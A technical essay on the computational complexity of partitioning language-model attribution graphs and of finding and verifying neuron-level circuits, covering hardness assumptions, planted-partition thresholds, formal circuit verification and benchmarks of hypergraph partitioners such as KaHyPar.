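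If ETH were true, no polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a factor of

n^(1 / (log log n)^δ)

for balanced hypergraph partitioning, for some constant δ > 0. This factor eventually exceeds every power of log n. The theorem covers any fixed number of blocks and any ε, and it holds even for hyperDAGs in which each node belongs to at most two hyperedges.

The proof starts from a problem called Smallest p-Edge Subgraph: given a graph, choose as few nodes as possible so that at least p edges run between them. In the eight-node example with p = 3, the triangle f, g, h is one of the best answers, with three nodes. Papp and colleagues turn such a graph into a hypergraph in four steps:

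1. They replace each edge of the original graph with a cluster of nodes so tightly connected that cutting through it would cost too much.
2. They add two very large clusters, one red and one blue, that are too big to share a block.
3. They choose the sizes so that a partition is balanced only if at least p of the edge clusters join the red block.
4. For each original node v, they add one hyperedge that contains a node from the cluster of every edge at v, plus one node that has to be blue.

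The hyperedge of v is cut exactly when at least one edge at v has its cluster in the red block. In the example, choosing the clusters of the triangle's three edges cuts three hyperedges, those of f, g and h, while choosing the clusters of the edges ab, cd and fg cuts six. The number of cut hyperedges is the number of original nodes that the chosen edges touch. Any guarantee for hypergraph partitioning would therefore also hold for Smallest p-Edge Subgraph.

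In late October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so ETH is false, and the theorem as stated no longer rules anything out. But Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, points out that the consequences of ETH may still be true. The algorithm also has little practical importance. In a later post, Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the SAT solvers people already use.

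The reduction from Smallest p-Edge Subgraph doesn't depend on ETH, so any other evidence that that problem is hard carries over to partitioning. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016), revised within days of the refutation, provides such evidence. It now assumes Almost-ETH, which is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−γ)) steps for any constant γ > 0. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't contradict this, because the exponent in its running time eventually exceeds n^c for every constant c < 1.

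Manurangsi first makes the 3-SAT problem easier to tell apart from its opposite: either some choice satisfies every condition, or every choice violates at least a fixed share of them. The next step builds a graph with one node for each way of setting ℓ of the n variables. Two nodes share an edge if their settings agree and together violate no condition. If some choice satisfies all the conditions, the pieces of that choice are all connected to one another. If none does, every set of the same number of nodes has a density of at most

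2^(−δℓ⁴ / n³)

for some constant δ > 0, so it has very few edges. For this to be small, ℓ has to be larger than about n^(3/4), which makes the graph far larger than any power of n. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP: solving 3-SAT has to take longer than building this enormous graph.

If Almost-ETH is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for Smallest p-Edge Subgraph, for any constant ε > 0. By the reduction, the same limit applies to balanced hypergraph partitioning. This limit is somewhat weaker than the old one but still exceeds every power of log n for large enough graphs. So under Almost-ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm for hypergraph partitioning can match the guarantee for splitting ordinary graphs.

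The new assumption is also less ad hoc than it may seem. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved that it is equivalent to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990, nine years before ETH. They found that many results based on ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents. They also proposed weaker hypotheses to use if this one also fails.

Papp and colleagues listed three further assumptions that would give stronger limits. One of them, a variant of ETH for approximate solutions, is now known to be false too. The other two concern functions used in cryptography and the difficulty of finding dense parts of random hypergraphs. The hypergraph assumption would rule out any approximation factor below about n^(1/12). For the number of neurons in Llama, that is only about 3, but such formulas describe what happens as graphs keep growing and set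 no limit for any particular graph.

The refutation of ETH also removed the basis for a result about running time. Papp and colleagues had shown, assuming a stronger form of ETH, that no algorithm can guarantee a finite approximation factor in much less than n² steps when partitioning with somewhat more than log n separate balance constraints. That stronger form is false because ETH is. But their proof uses the problem of finding two vectors with a dot product of zero in a long list, and their conclusion would still hold if that problem needs about n² steps, which it may.

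### Unique Games and small, separate groups

A unique game is a graph in which each node needs one of a fixed number of labels. Every edge carries a rule that matches each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each label for one node, because the rules then fix the labels of all nodes connected to it. Subhash Khot's 2002 Unique Games Conjecture concerns games in which the best labelling satisfies nearly all the rules but not every one. It states that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell these games from games in which every labelling breaks nearly all the rules.

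An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI published the computer-checked proof in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, this makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the main tools for finding approximate solutions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results, lists direct proofs for two cut problems. Max-Cut asks for the split into two blocks with the most edges between them, and guaranteeing more than about 87.8% of the maximum is now known to be NP-hard. Min-UnCut asks for the split that leaves the fewest edges inside the two blocks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor unless P = NP. Earlier work had shown that the conjecture also rules out a constant factor for multicut, which separates given pairs of nodes by removing edges with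 the least total weight. Researchers would face this problem if they specified pairs of units that must not share a circuit.

Max-Cut and Min-UnCut become relevant to circuit discovery if the graph keeps negative weights, even though putting connected nodes in different blocks seems the opposite of what circuit discovery needs. If every edge has weight −1, minimising the total weight between blocks means cutting as many edges as possible, which is Max-Cut. A partitioner that accepts both signs therefore has to solve Max-Cut as a special case. Taking absolute values avoids the problem.

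For balanced cuts of ordinary graphs with positive weights, the strongest evidence against a constant-factor approximation has usually come from a different assumption, the small-set expansion hypothesis. *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2026) gives a convenient version for graphs whose weights are scaled so that each node's connections add up to 1. Under this hypothesis, for every η below 1/2 there is a fraction δ such that it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases in a graph of n nodes. In the first, some set of δn nodes sends at most a fraction η of its connection weight outside the set. In the second, every set of that size sends at least a fraction 1 − η outside.

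With η = 0.1, this means that no fast algorithm could reliably distinguish a graph containing a group with only 10% of its weight leaving from a graph in which every group of that size has at least 90% of its weight leaving. Of the assumptions in this area, this hypothesis is the closest to circuit discovery, because it concerns whether an algorithm can find even one well-separated group. The proofs about balance concern how to pack groups that are already obvious.

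*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) uses a known consequence of the hypothesis for balanced cuts. If the hypothesis is true, it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph with a balanced cut that removes roughly a fraction ε of the edges from one in which every balanced cut removes at least on the order of √ε. For ε = 0.0001, the two fractions differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants, and the factor grows without limit as ε shrinks. The eigenvector method's guarantee has the same square root, so this simple method may be close to the best possible in the worst case.

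The proof of Unique Games didn't settle the small-set expansion hypothesis, because the hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture but isn't known to follow from it. *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani, 2010) showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the games must also satisfy a condition on how well connected their graphs are. Both November 2026 papers on spanning trees still assume the hypothesis. However, the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes work on the hardness of uniform sparsest cut, which minimises the cut relative to the number of pairs of nodes it separates and is closely related to balanced cuts. Some limits of this kind may therefore no longer depend on the hypothesis.

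### Graphs with clear blocks

All of these results concern the worst case. One can prove a problem hard by constructing some graphs on which every fast algorithm fails, and the graphs constructed above look nothing like those of a language model. Hardness would rule out global circuit discovery only if the graphs of actual models were among the hard ones.

The planted partition model gives a better idea of what to expect. It is a stochastic block model that divides the nodes into hidden groups of equal size and then draws edges at random, with a higher probability inside groups than between them. An algorithm has to recover the groups from the edges alone, and its output can be compared with the correct answer.

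Suppose there are two groups, and that each node has on average d_in neighbours in its own group and d_out in the other. In a very large sparse graph, a fast algorithm can find a partition that matches the hidden one better than chance if

(d_in − d_out)² > d_in + d_out.

Below this detectability threshold, no algorithm can detect the groups, however long it runs. Physicists predicted the threshold in 2011, and mathematicians later proved it. If nodes have 10 connections on average, the number inside the group has to exceed the number outside by more than √10, or about 3.2, so at least 6.6 of the 10 must be inside. If nodes have 100 connections, the difference has to exceed 10, so just over 55 inside are enough. With more connections per node, fainter groups become detectable.

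Recovering the group of every single node takes a clearer separation. For a graph with n nodes, the condition is approximately

(√d_in − √d_out)² > ln n.

Suppose a graph with as many nodes as Llama has MLP neurons is split into two hidden halves, and each neuron has 100 connections inside its own half. If each neuron has fewer than about 41 connections to the other half, a fast algorithm can recover the halves exactly. The hidden partition is then the smallest balanced cut, so this case is easy even though the general problem is NP-hard. Between about 41 and 86 connections, an algorithm can recover the halves only in part. Above 86, the edges carry no usable information about the halves.

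A map of circuits would have thousands of groups instead of two. For k equal groups, the known fast algorithms work if a neuron's d_in exceeds its number of neighbours in any one other group by more than the square root of its total number of connections. With 100 connections per neuron and 10,000 groups, about 10 connections inside the group would be enough, even though the other 90% would go to neurons outside it. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes groups much larger than Llama's, which would average 46 neurons. It is still plausible, because 10 connections among 45 possible partners is a density more than 1,000 times that of the surrounding graph.

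So an algorithm can detect groups that depend far too much on the rest of the model to qualify as circuits. If a model divides into circuits whose connection weight is mostly internal, those circuits should lie well above the threshold. Circuits are likely to be easiest to find in the graphs where they would be most useful.

At the other extreme, a model might have no separate circuits at all. The best partition would then reflect only chance, so even an exact solution to the NP-hard problem would reveal nothing about circuits. Maximising modularity produced such partitions when Peixoto applied it to random networks, and minimising cuts does the same. In a random graph with 100 connections per node, the best split into halves cuts about 42% of the edges, compared with about 50% for an arbitrary split.

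The difficult cases lie in between. With five or more equal groups, there can be a range in which the edges contain enough information to identify the groups but no known fast algorithm can find them. A language model's circuits could fall in this range, particularly if many units belong to several circuits. Allowing a partitioner to copy such units into more than one block raises separate hardness questions. Real attribution graphs also have hubs, layers and probably circuits of very different sizes, any of which could move the threshold in either direction. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a particular program, such as KaHyPar or Leiden, will succeed wherever some fast algorithm can.

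Researchers could measure this directly by taking a model's attribution graph, rewiring it at random while keeping the total weight between each pair of layers, and then planting groups of known size and strength. The weakest groups the partitioner recovered would show what it can detect in a graph of this kind. Without such a test, if a search found no clear blocks in a language model, researchers couldn't tell whether the model has no separate circuits or the partitioner missed them.

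## How hard is it to find and verify a circuit?

Even a perfect partition would show only how strongly the blocks connect to one another. Whether a block is a circuit depends on what the model does when everything outside the block is ablated, and we can't determine that from the cut, even if the cut is zero.

Consider a network whose inputs are lists of 0s and 1s and whose output is A(x) + B(x), where A and B are two groups of neurons with no connections between them. A can compute anything. B tests whether the input satisfies a list of 3-SAT conditions. For the condition "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1", one neuron in B computes

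ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

which is 1 if the input violates the condition and 0 otherwise. A last neuron computes ReLU(1 − v), where v is the number of violated conditions, so B outputs 1 if the input satisfies all of them and 0 if it doesn't.

Since A and B share only the input and the output, a partitioner can separate them without cutting anything. But A alone reproduces the network on every input only if no input satisfies all the conditions. Deciding whether no such input exists is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always tell whether one exists.

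The difficulty arises beyond this example. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks always stay within a distance ε of each other. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) extends the result to networks that only have to agree on their top answer, which for a language model would mean predicting the same next token.

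### The main queries

Finding a circuit can be even harder than checking one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed a range of such problems for standalone MLPs, treating each neuron as a unit. Their results are also relevant to finding neuron-level circuits in language models.

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full model when all other neurons are set to zero. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the question is whether a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons exists. Answering this for a single input is NP-complete. Such a circuit may be hard to find, but anyone can check a candidate by running the model twice, once in full and once with all other neurons set to zero. Researchers can also translate the problem into SAT and use existing solvers.

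If the circuit has to match the model on every input, even checking a guessed circuit is a coNP problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a circuit exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP, so an efficient translation into SAT is unlikely to exist. The table gives their results for the main queries.

| Task | Given inputs | All inputs | Do small parameters help? | Near-optimal approximation |
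|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | No | Ruled out |
| Find one that also contains no smaller sufficient circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard | No | Open |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard | No | Ruled out |
| Find at most k neurons that produce another input's output when given their activations from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard | No | Ruled out |
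| Find at most k neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | No | Ruled out |
| Decide whether the output survives the ablation of any k neurons from a set H | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | Yes, if H is small | Open |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Open | Not needed | Not applicable |

The column on parameters covers a common way around NP-hardness, which is to find an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in some quantity that stays small in practice. Adolfi and colleagues tried quantities such as the depth of the network, the number of outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit, but for most queries none of them helps. Even small circuits can be hard to find, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 10³¹ sets of six MLP neurons and a general method is unlikely to avoid this kind of growth. The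 results on parameters assume that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Accepting an approximate solution doesn't make the queries marked "ruled out" much easier. No fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms, even if the algorithm can make random choices and occasional errors. A much weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size, might still be possible.

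These are worst-case results, and trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give inconsistent results. This inconsistency is fairly weak evidence. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit can change with the wording of the prompts, so two searches may give different results because they are solving different problems.

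### All inputs or a sample

Testing a circuit on sampled prompts avoids the hardness because bounding how often the circuit and the model disagree is an easier problem. If researchers draw 8,000 prompts at random from a collection and the circuit predicts the same next token as the model on every one, they can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about one in 2,700 prompts from that collection. In general, if there are no disagreements on N random prompts, the limit is about 3/N, regardless of the model's size or the number of possible prompts.

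The claim doesn't establish anything definite about any particular prompt outside the sample, or about prompts from elsewhere. If the network with A and B has 100 inputs and exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings satisfies all the conditions, A will almost certainly pass a random test. Trying every setting is infeasible, and so is trying every ten-token prompt on Llama, whose vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows some 10⁵¹ of them. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two kinds of claim helps explain why circuits that look faithful on one dataset often fail on another.

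The gap can appear even in a small system. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studied a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 regions, each with four possible values. Keeping 11 regions was enough to preserve the classifier's predictions on 510 test inputs, but preserving them on all 4.3 billion combinations required 15. Simas removed parts of the input, but the same logic applies to removing internal units. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could compare its branches instead of trying every combination, a shortcut that is rarely available for neural networks.

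Most of those 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like digits, so the stricter claim may be stronger than necessary. A low average error rate on realistic text is enough for many purposes, but it does little to rule out a hidden response to one rare phrase.

Statistical tests can still identify poor circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six published circuits for preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality. The circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

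Testing thousands of blocks at once requires a larger sample, because some poor blocks will pass by luck. If 10,000 blocks each disagreed with the model on one prompt in 2,700, about 500 would pass a test with 8,000 prompts. Making the same claim about all 10,000 blocks together would take only about four times as many prompts, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks. The test prompts must also differ from those used to produce the graph, because a block may fit the original prompts better than it fits others.

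### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality with a circuit of six units. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its units compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the XOR of all six units. Pairs of equal units cancel, so the output is always x₂. A smaller circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

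- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is faithful and removing at least one of its units breaks it. All six units together qualify because removing v₁ leaves an output of 0, even though v₆ does nothing.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single unit breaks it. This is true of {v₁, v₂, v₃}, although removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave v₁, which is faithful by itself.
- It is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is faithful. An example is {v₂, v₄}, which computes x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂.
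- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer units. Here that is {v₁}.

A greedy search, which tries each unit once and removes it if the circuit stays faithful, can return a circuit much larger than the smallest faithful one. If it starts with v₆ and works backwards, it removes v₆ but then keeps the other five units, because removing any one of them changes the output. A single unit would have been enough. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found a similar problem with a widely used set of tests for whether a circuit is faithful, complete and minimal. They found that a circuit can pass all three tests even when a smaller circuit also passes them.

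Quasi-minimal circuits take far fewer tests to find than locally minimal ones. Adolfi and colleagues put the units in some order and use binary search. With the order v₆ to v₁, the search first removes v₆, v₅ and v₄, which leaves a faithful circuit. Removing v₃ as well breaks it, so after two tests the search returns {v₁, v₂, v₃}, a circuit that needs v₃. In the opposite order, the search also takes two tests but returns all six units. For Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons, this method takes about 19 tests, while one greedy pass takes 458,752. Repeating the passes until the circuit is locally minimal could take about 100 billion tests.

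Adolfi and colleagues point out that ACDC, a search that removes connections one by one, runs in polynomial time and so is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem. It is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many unnecessary parts.

The six-unit example also shows that adding units can break a faithful circuit. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂. A block that contains a complete circuit and one unrelated unit could therefore fail an ablation test. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding units can't break a circuit that meets a stricter definition of faithfulness. The circuit must work for every input in a region and for every activation that the other units can take in a region at least as large, including combinations of activations from different inputs. Under this definition, a single greedy pass always gives a subset-minimal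 circuit.

A behaviour can also have more than one circuit. {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no units, and both are subset-minimal. Ablating v₂ in the full network changes the output, so someone who tested the units one by one would call v₂ essential, even though v₁ alone is enough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this non-uniqueness for circuits made of larger components and says it remains an open question for circuits made of learned features.

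### Guarantees for small networks

Hadad and colleagues also produced circuits with proofs. They joined each candidate circuit to the full network, gave both the same input, and used the program α,β-CROWN to verify that their outputs could never differ by more than a set tolerance. Each proof covered three images and every version of them in which no pixel changed by more than a small amount. For comparison, they ran the same greedy search but checked each candidate only on the three original images.

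| Images | Units in the network | Average circuit size: checked on samples / proved | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
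| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

A filter is a unit that detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image. The digit network has only 10,479 parameters. The searches without proofs took less than a third of a second on average.

The sampled circuits' low success rates are less bad than they look, because the sample had only three images and a circuit failed if even one altered image in the region broke it. The comparison therefore shows that passing a few tests is poor evidence of how a circuit performs in the worst case, but we can't infer much from it about performance on typical images.

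The proofs quickly get harder as the claim gets broader. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes five times as large in the digit images, the average circuit grew to about 29 of the 34 neurons and took 28 minutes to find. They also checked whether circuits still worked when the ablated units could take a range of values. On the network for everyday objects, 31% of the checks of finished circuits ran out of time. Verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods with formal guarantees still work only on small models.

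One way to verify circuits in larger models is to limit the claim and change the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verified a three-edge circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. A solver also proved that small changes to the last vector in the residual stream would not alter any of these choices. The full set of checks took 67 seconds.

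To make the proof possible, Somani replaced the functions that are hardest to verify, removed the model's normalisation steps and substituted short programs for the attention heads in the circuit. The proof therefore applies only to the rebuilt model on the listed prompts. In a nearly identical task with brackets, the only circuit that was right on every prompt kept all 144 attention heads.

### What a partition could contribute

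A partition gives researchers a limited list of candidates. If it divides Llama's MLP neurons into 10,000 blocks, they can test each block once, whereas testing every set of six neurons would take 10³¹ tests. When a behaviour needs several blocks, finding the right combination is the same hard problem, but there are far fewer blocks than neurons to search. One greedy pass would take 10,000 tests instead of 458,752, and finding a locally minimal set of blocks would take at most about 50 million instead of 100 billion.

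Small blocks also make an exhaustive search possible. A block of eight neurons has only 256 subsets, so researchers could test them all on a sample of prompts to find the smallest faithful circuit inside the block. This would also reveal a circuit that fails only because the block contains an extra unit. The search corresponds to the one case in which Adolfi and colleagues found that a small parameter helps, where the ablated neurons come from a small set H. For all inputs, their result also requires few input neurons. But the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron, so a block of 20 has about a million, and one of 46, the average size here, has about 70 trillion. The search would also miss any smaller circuit whose units lie in different blocks.

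Partitioning doesn't make it easier to verify a circuit on all inputs. Proving that a block of 46 neurons is enough for some behaviour requires showing that ablating the other 458,706 wouldn't change that behaviour on any input, so the proof concerns nearly the whole model however small the block is.

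## How close to optimal are the partitions found in practice?

A partitioner returns a partition and its cut, but doesn't show how much smaller the cut could have been. The hardness results don't show this either, because they concern worst-case graphs. Nobody knows the smallest cut for graphs of practical size, so researchers have to judge partitions indirectly.

### Measuring quality without the optimum

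The most common method is to run several programs on the same graphs and compare each result with the best one found. A performance profile summarises the results over many graphs by giving, for a chosen factor τ, the share of graphs on which a program's objective value was at most τ times the lowest value any program reached. If the lowest value was 100, a partition with a value of 108 counts for τ = 1.1 but not for τ = 1.05. This comparison can show that a program is bad, but not that the best one is good, since all of them may be far from the optimum.

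Researchers can also test a program on artificial graphs with a planted partition, whose cut a good program should at least match. If the planted groups have many connections between them, another partition can have a smaller cut by chance, so a program may beat the planted cut while putting nodes in the wrong groups.

On small graphs, an exact solver can find the optimum. The eight-node example has only 35 splits into equal halves, and trying them all shows that the smallest cut is 4. A 40-node graph has about 69 billion such splits. Exact solvers skip most of these by proving that whole sets of partitions can't beat the best one found so far, but they still become too slow as graphs grow.

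A lower bound can give a guarantee without finding the optimum. If a program finds a cut of 105 and someone proves that no cut is below 100, the program's cut is at most 5% above the minimum. One classical bound uses λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with the nodes' degrees on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. Splitting n nodes into groups of s and n − s cuts at least

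λ₂ s (n − s) / n

edges. In the eight-node graph λ₂ is about 0.37, which gives 0.70 for a 5/3 split and 0.75 for a 4/4 split. A cut contains a whole number of edges, so both splits must cut at least one. This proves that no 5/3 split beats the natural one, which cuts exactly one edge. For the 4/4 split, however, the true minimum is four times the bound.

### KaHyPar against older programs

The main comparisons of hypergraph partitioners use the same 488 hypergraphs. Only 28 come from chip design, while 184 represent sparse matrices and 276 represent logical formulas from a competition for SAT solvers.

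Schlag and colleagues divided each hypergraph into 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 blocks with ε = 0.03, for a total of 3,416 tasks. They ran nearly every program ten times per task with different random seeds. KaHyPar had the lowest average connectivity metric on 68.4% of the tasks and came within 10% of the lowest on 94%. The version of hMETIS that uses recursive bisection came within 10% on about 77%, but did far worse on some of the others. PaToH, a program from scientific computing, typically had values about 7% higher than KaHyPar's but took less than a tenth of the time.

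A program can also reach a low objective value by violating the balance constraint. More than 14% of the partitions from the direct k-way version of hMETIS violated this constraint.

Gottesbüren and colleagues later ran the parallel program Mt-KaHyPar on the same tasks. The table gives the median reduction in the partitioning objective and the average running times.

| Program | Compared with | Median reduction in cost | Average times |
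|---|---|---|---|
| Mt-KaHyPar, fast setting | PaToH, default | 6.6% | 0.9 s and 1.2 s |
| Mt-KaHyPar, fast setting | PaToH, quality setting | 1.2% | 0.9 s and 5.9 s |
| Mt-KaHyPar, best setting | PaToH, quality setting | 6.4% | 5.1 s and 5.9 s |
| Mt-KaHyPar, best setting | KaHyPar | About equal | 5.1 s and 49 s |
| KaHyPar without flows | hMETIS, recursive bisection | 0.5% | 28 s and 93 s |
| KaHyPar without flows | hMETIS, direct k-way | 2.6% | 28 s and 74 s |

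Mt-KaHyPar ran on ten processor threads and the other programs on one. With a single thread, its best setting took about 30 seconds, which is still faster than KaHyPar.

Partitions from different programs typically differ in quality by only a few per cent, even when the programs were written two decades apart. All of the programs could be finding partitions close to the optimum, but they all use the multilevel scheme, so they could also share its weaknesses.

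### What hours of extra search can gain

If a program's partitions are far from optimal, a longer search should find much better ones. KaHyPar breaks ties at random wherever possible, so repeated runs give different partitions and the user can keep the best. *Memetic Multilevel Hypergraph Partitioning* (Andre, Schlag and Schulz, 2017) combines such partitions in an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with up to 50 partitions from KaHyPar and creates new ones, either by running the multilevel scheme again on a single partition or by combining several. To combine two, it merges nodes during coarsening only if both partitions put them in the same block. It then starts from the better partition on the smallest hypergraph and uses refinement to search for the best block for each node on which the two disagree. The result is never worse than the better of the two.

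Andre and colleagues gave each program eight hours per task on 700 tasks. The evolutionary algorithm found the best partition on 648 of them. Its objective values were on average 3.4% lower than those from repeated runs of KaHyPar, which did not yet include flow-based refinement. The difference grew from 0.9% with two blocks to 5.4% with 128.

*Multilevel Memetic Hypergraph Partitioning with Greedy Recombination* (Acikalin and Caskurlu, 2022) added another way of combining partitions, which copies the best blocks from each. With eight hours per task, the new program found the best partition on 125 of 150 tasks, but its objective values were on average only 0.57% lower than those of the earlier evolutionary algorithm. The programs differed more on their worst tasks, where the new program's objective value was 1% above the best known, compared with 8% for the earlier evolutionary algorithm,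 12% for KaHyPar, 82% for PaToH and 284% for hMETIS.

Such small gains from so much extra search would be expected near the optimum, but they don't prove that the partitions are close to it, because both evolutionary algorithms rely on KaHyPar for coarsening and refinement. There were also no exact solutions to compare them with. Gottesbüren and colleagues left out integer programming methods because these would have taken too long on their benchmarks.

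The results may also not apply to a map of circuits. The gain from evolutionary search grew with the number of blocks, so with thousands of blocks ordinary programs may be further from the optimum. Gottesbüren and colleagues warn that with very many blocks, existing programs often have trouble balancing them or take too long to finish. Every hyperedge in their benchmarks has the same weight, whereas attribution scores vary widely.

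### What is lost without the multilevel scheme

Leaving out the multilevel scheme worsens partitions by far more than a few per cent. HYPE, the only program without it in the comparison by Schlag and colleagues, had objective values about ten times as high as KaHyPar's. For ordinary graphs, Salwasser, Gottesbüren and colleagues (2024), in *Tera-Scale Multilevel Graph Partitioning*, compared their multilevel program TeraPart with XtraPuLP, a single-level program for very large graphs, and found that XtraPuLP cut between 5.56 and 68.44 times as many edges. If TeraPart cut 1% of a graph's edges, XtraPuLP would cut between 5.6% and 68% at these ratios. At 68%, most of a typical node's connections would lead out of its block, so the blocks would be poor candidates for circuits.

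The choice of refinement method matters much less. On five web graphs divided into 64 blocks, Salwasser and colleagues found that TeraPart cut 4% to 13% fewer edges with the Fiduccia–Mattheyses algorithm than with label propagation. On the largest of these graphs, Fiduccia–Mattheyses took about 37 minutes, compared with three for label propagation.

Both single-level programs differ from their multilevel competitors in other ways, so the lack of multiple levels may not explain the whole gap. A multilevel program is still the better choice for partitioning a language model if the graph fits in memory, and the choice among the leading ones matters less.

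### Heuristics against exact optima

For modularity, researchers have compared fast algorithms with exact optima. Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2023), in *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition*, used 60 real networks with at most 2,812 edges and 20 small random graphs. They wrote the problem as an integer program with a variable x_ij for each pair of nodes, equal to 0 if the two share a community and 1 if they don't. The constraints have the form

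x_ik + x_jk ≥ x_ij.

If i and j both share a community with k, the left side is 0, so i and j must share a community too. A solver then finds a partition and proves that no other has higher modularity.

Leiden reached the optimum on 36.2% of the networks and Louvain on 18.7%. The average over all eight algorithms was 19.4%. The best, Combo, reached it on 55%. Combo can merge, split and recombine communities, and then improves them with a version of the Kernighan–Lin procedure.

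*Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms* (Aref and Mostajabdaveh, 2023) tested the same eight algorithms on 104 networks. The average rate rose to 43.9%, and Combo's rose to 90.4%. About half of these networks were artificial graphs with built-in communities, which suggests that the optimum is easier to find when a graph has clear groups. The paper also tested Bayan, an algorithm that computes an upper bound on the modularity and stops when its best partition is close enough to that bound. With a strict enough tolerance, Bayan found the optimum on 91.3% of the networks. When it misses the optimum, the bound limits how far off its partition can be.

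Missing the optimum would matter little if the partitions were nearly the same anyway. To check this, both studies used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which can be defined as

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a node's block in one partition reduces uncertainty about its block in the other. E is the value of I expected by chance for blocks of these sizes, and H is the average entropy of the two partitions. I equals H only if the partitions are identical, so the AMI is 1 for identical partitions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the eight-node graph, the natural split and the best 4/4 split differ only in where they place node e, but the graph is so small that this lowers the AMI to 0.5 (I is 0.55 bits, E is 0.12 and H is 0.98).

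Aref and colleagues found that every algorithm except Combo returned many partitions with an AMI below 0.6 relative to the nearest optimum. Partitions usually fell short of the maximum AMI of 1 by a larger percentage than they fell short of the maximum modularity. Some partitions with more than 95% of the maximum modularity were still quite different from any optimal one.

In a network of Facebook friends, the highest possible modularity was 0.7157714, with 28 communities. Combo found a partition with a modularity of 0.7157709 but only 13 communities. The AMI between the two partitions was still 0.949, so they put most people in much the same groups, and the missing communities were probably small. In a language model, such small groups could be what researchers are looking for, like the six neurons for "an".

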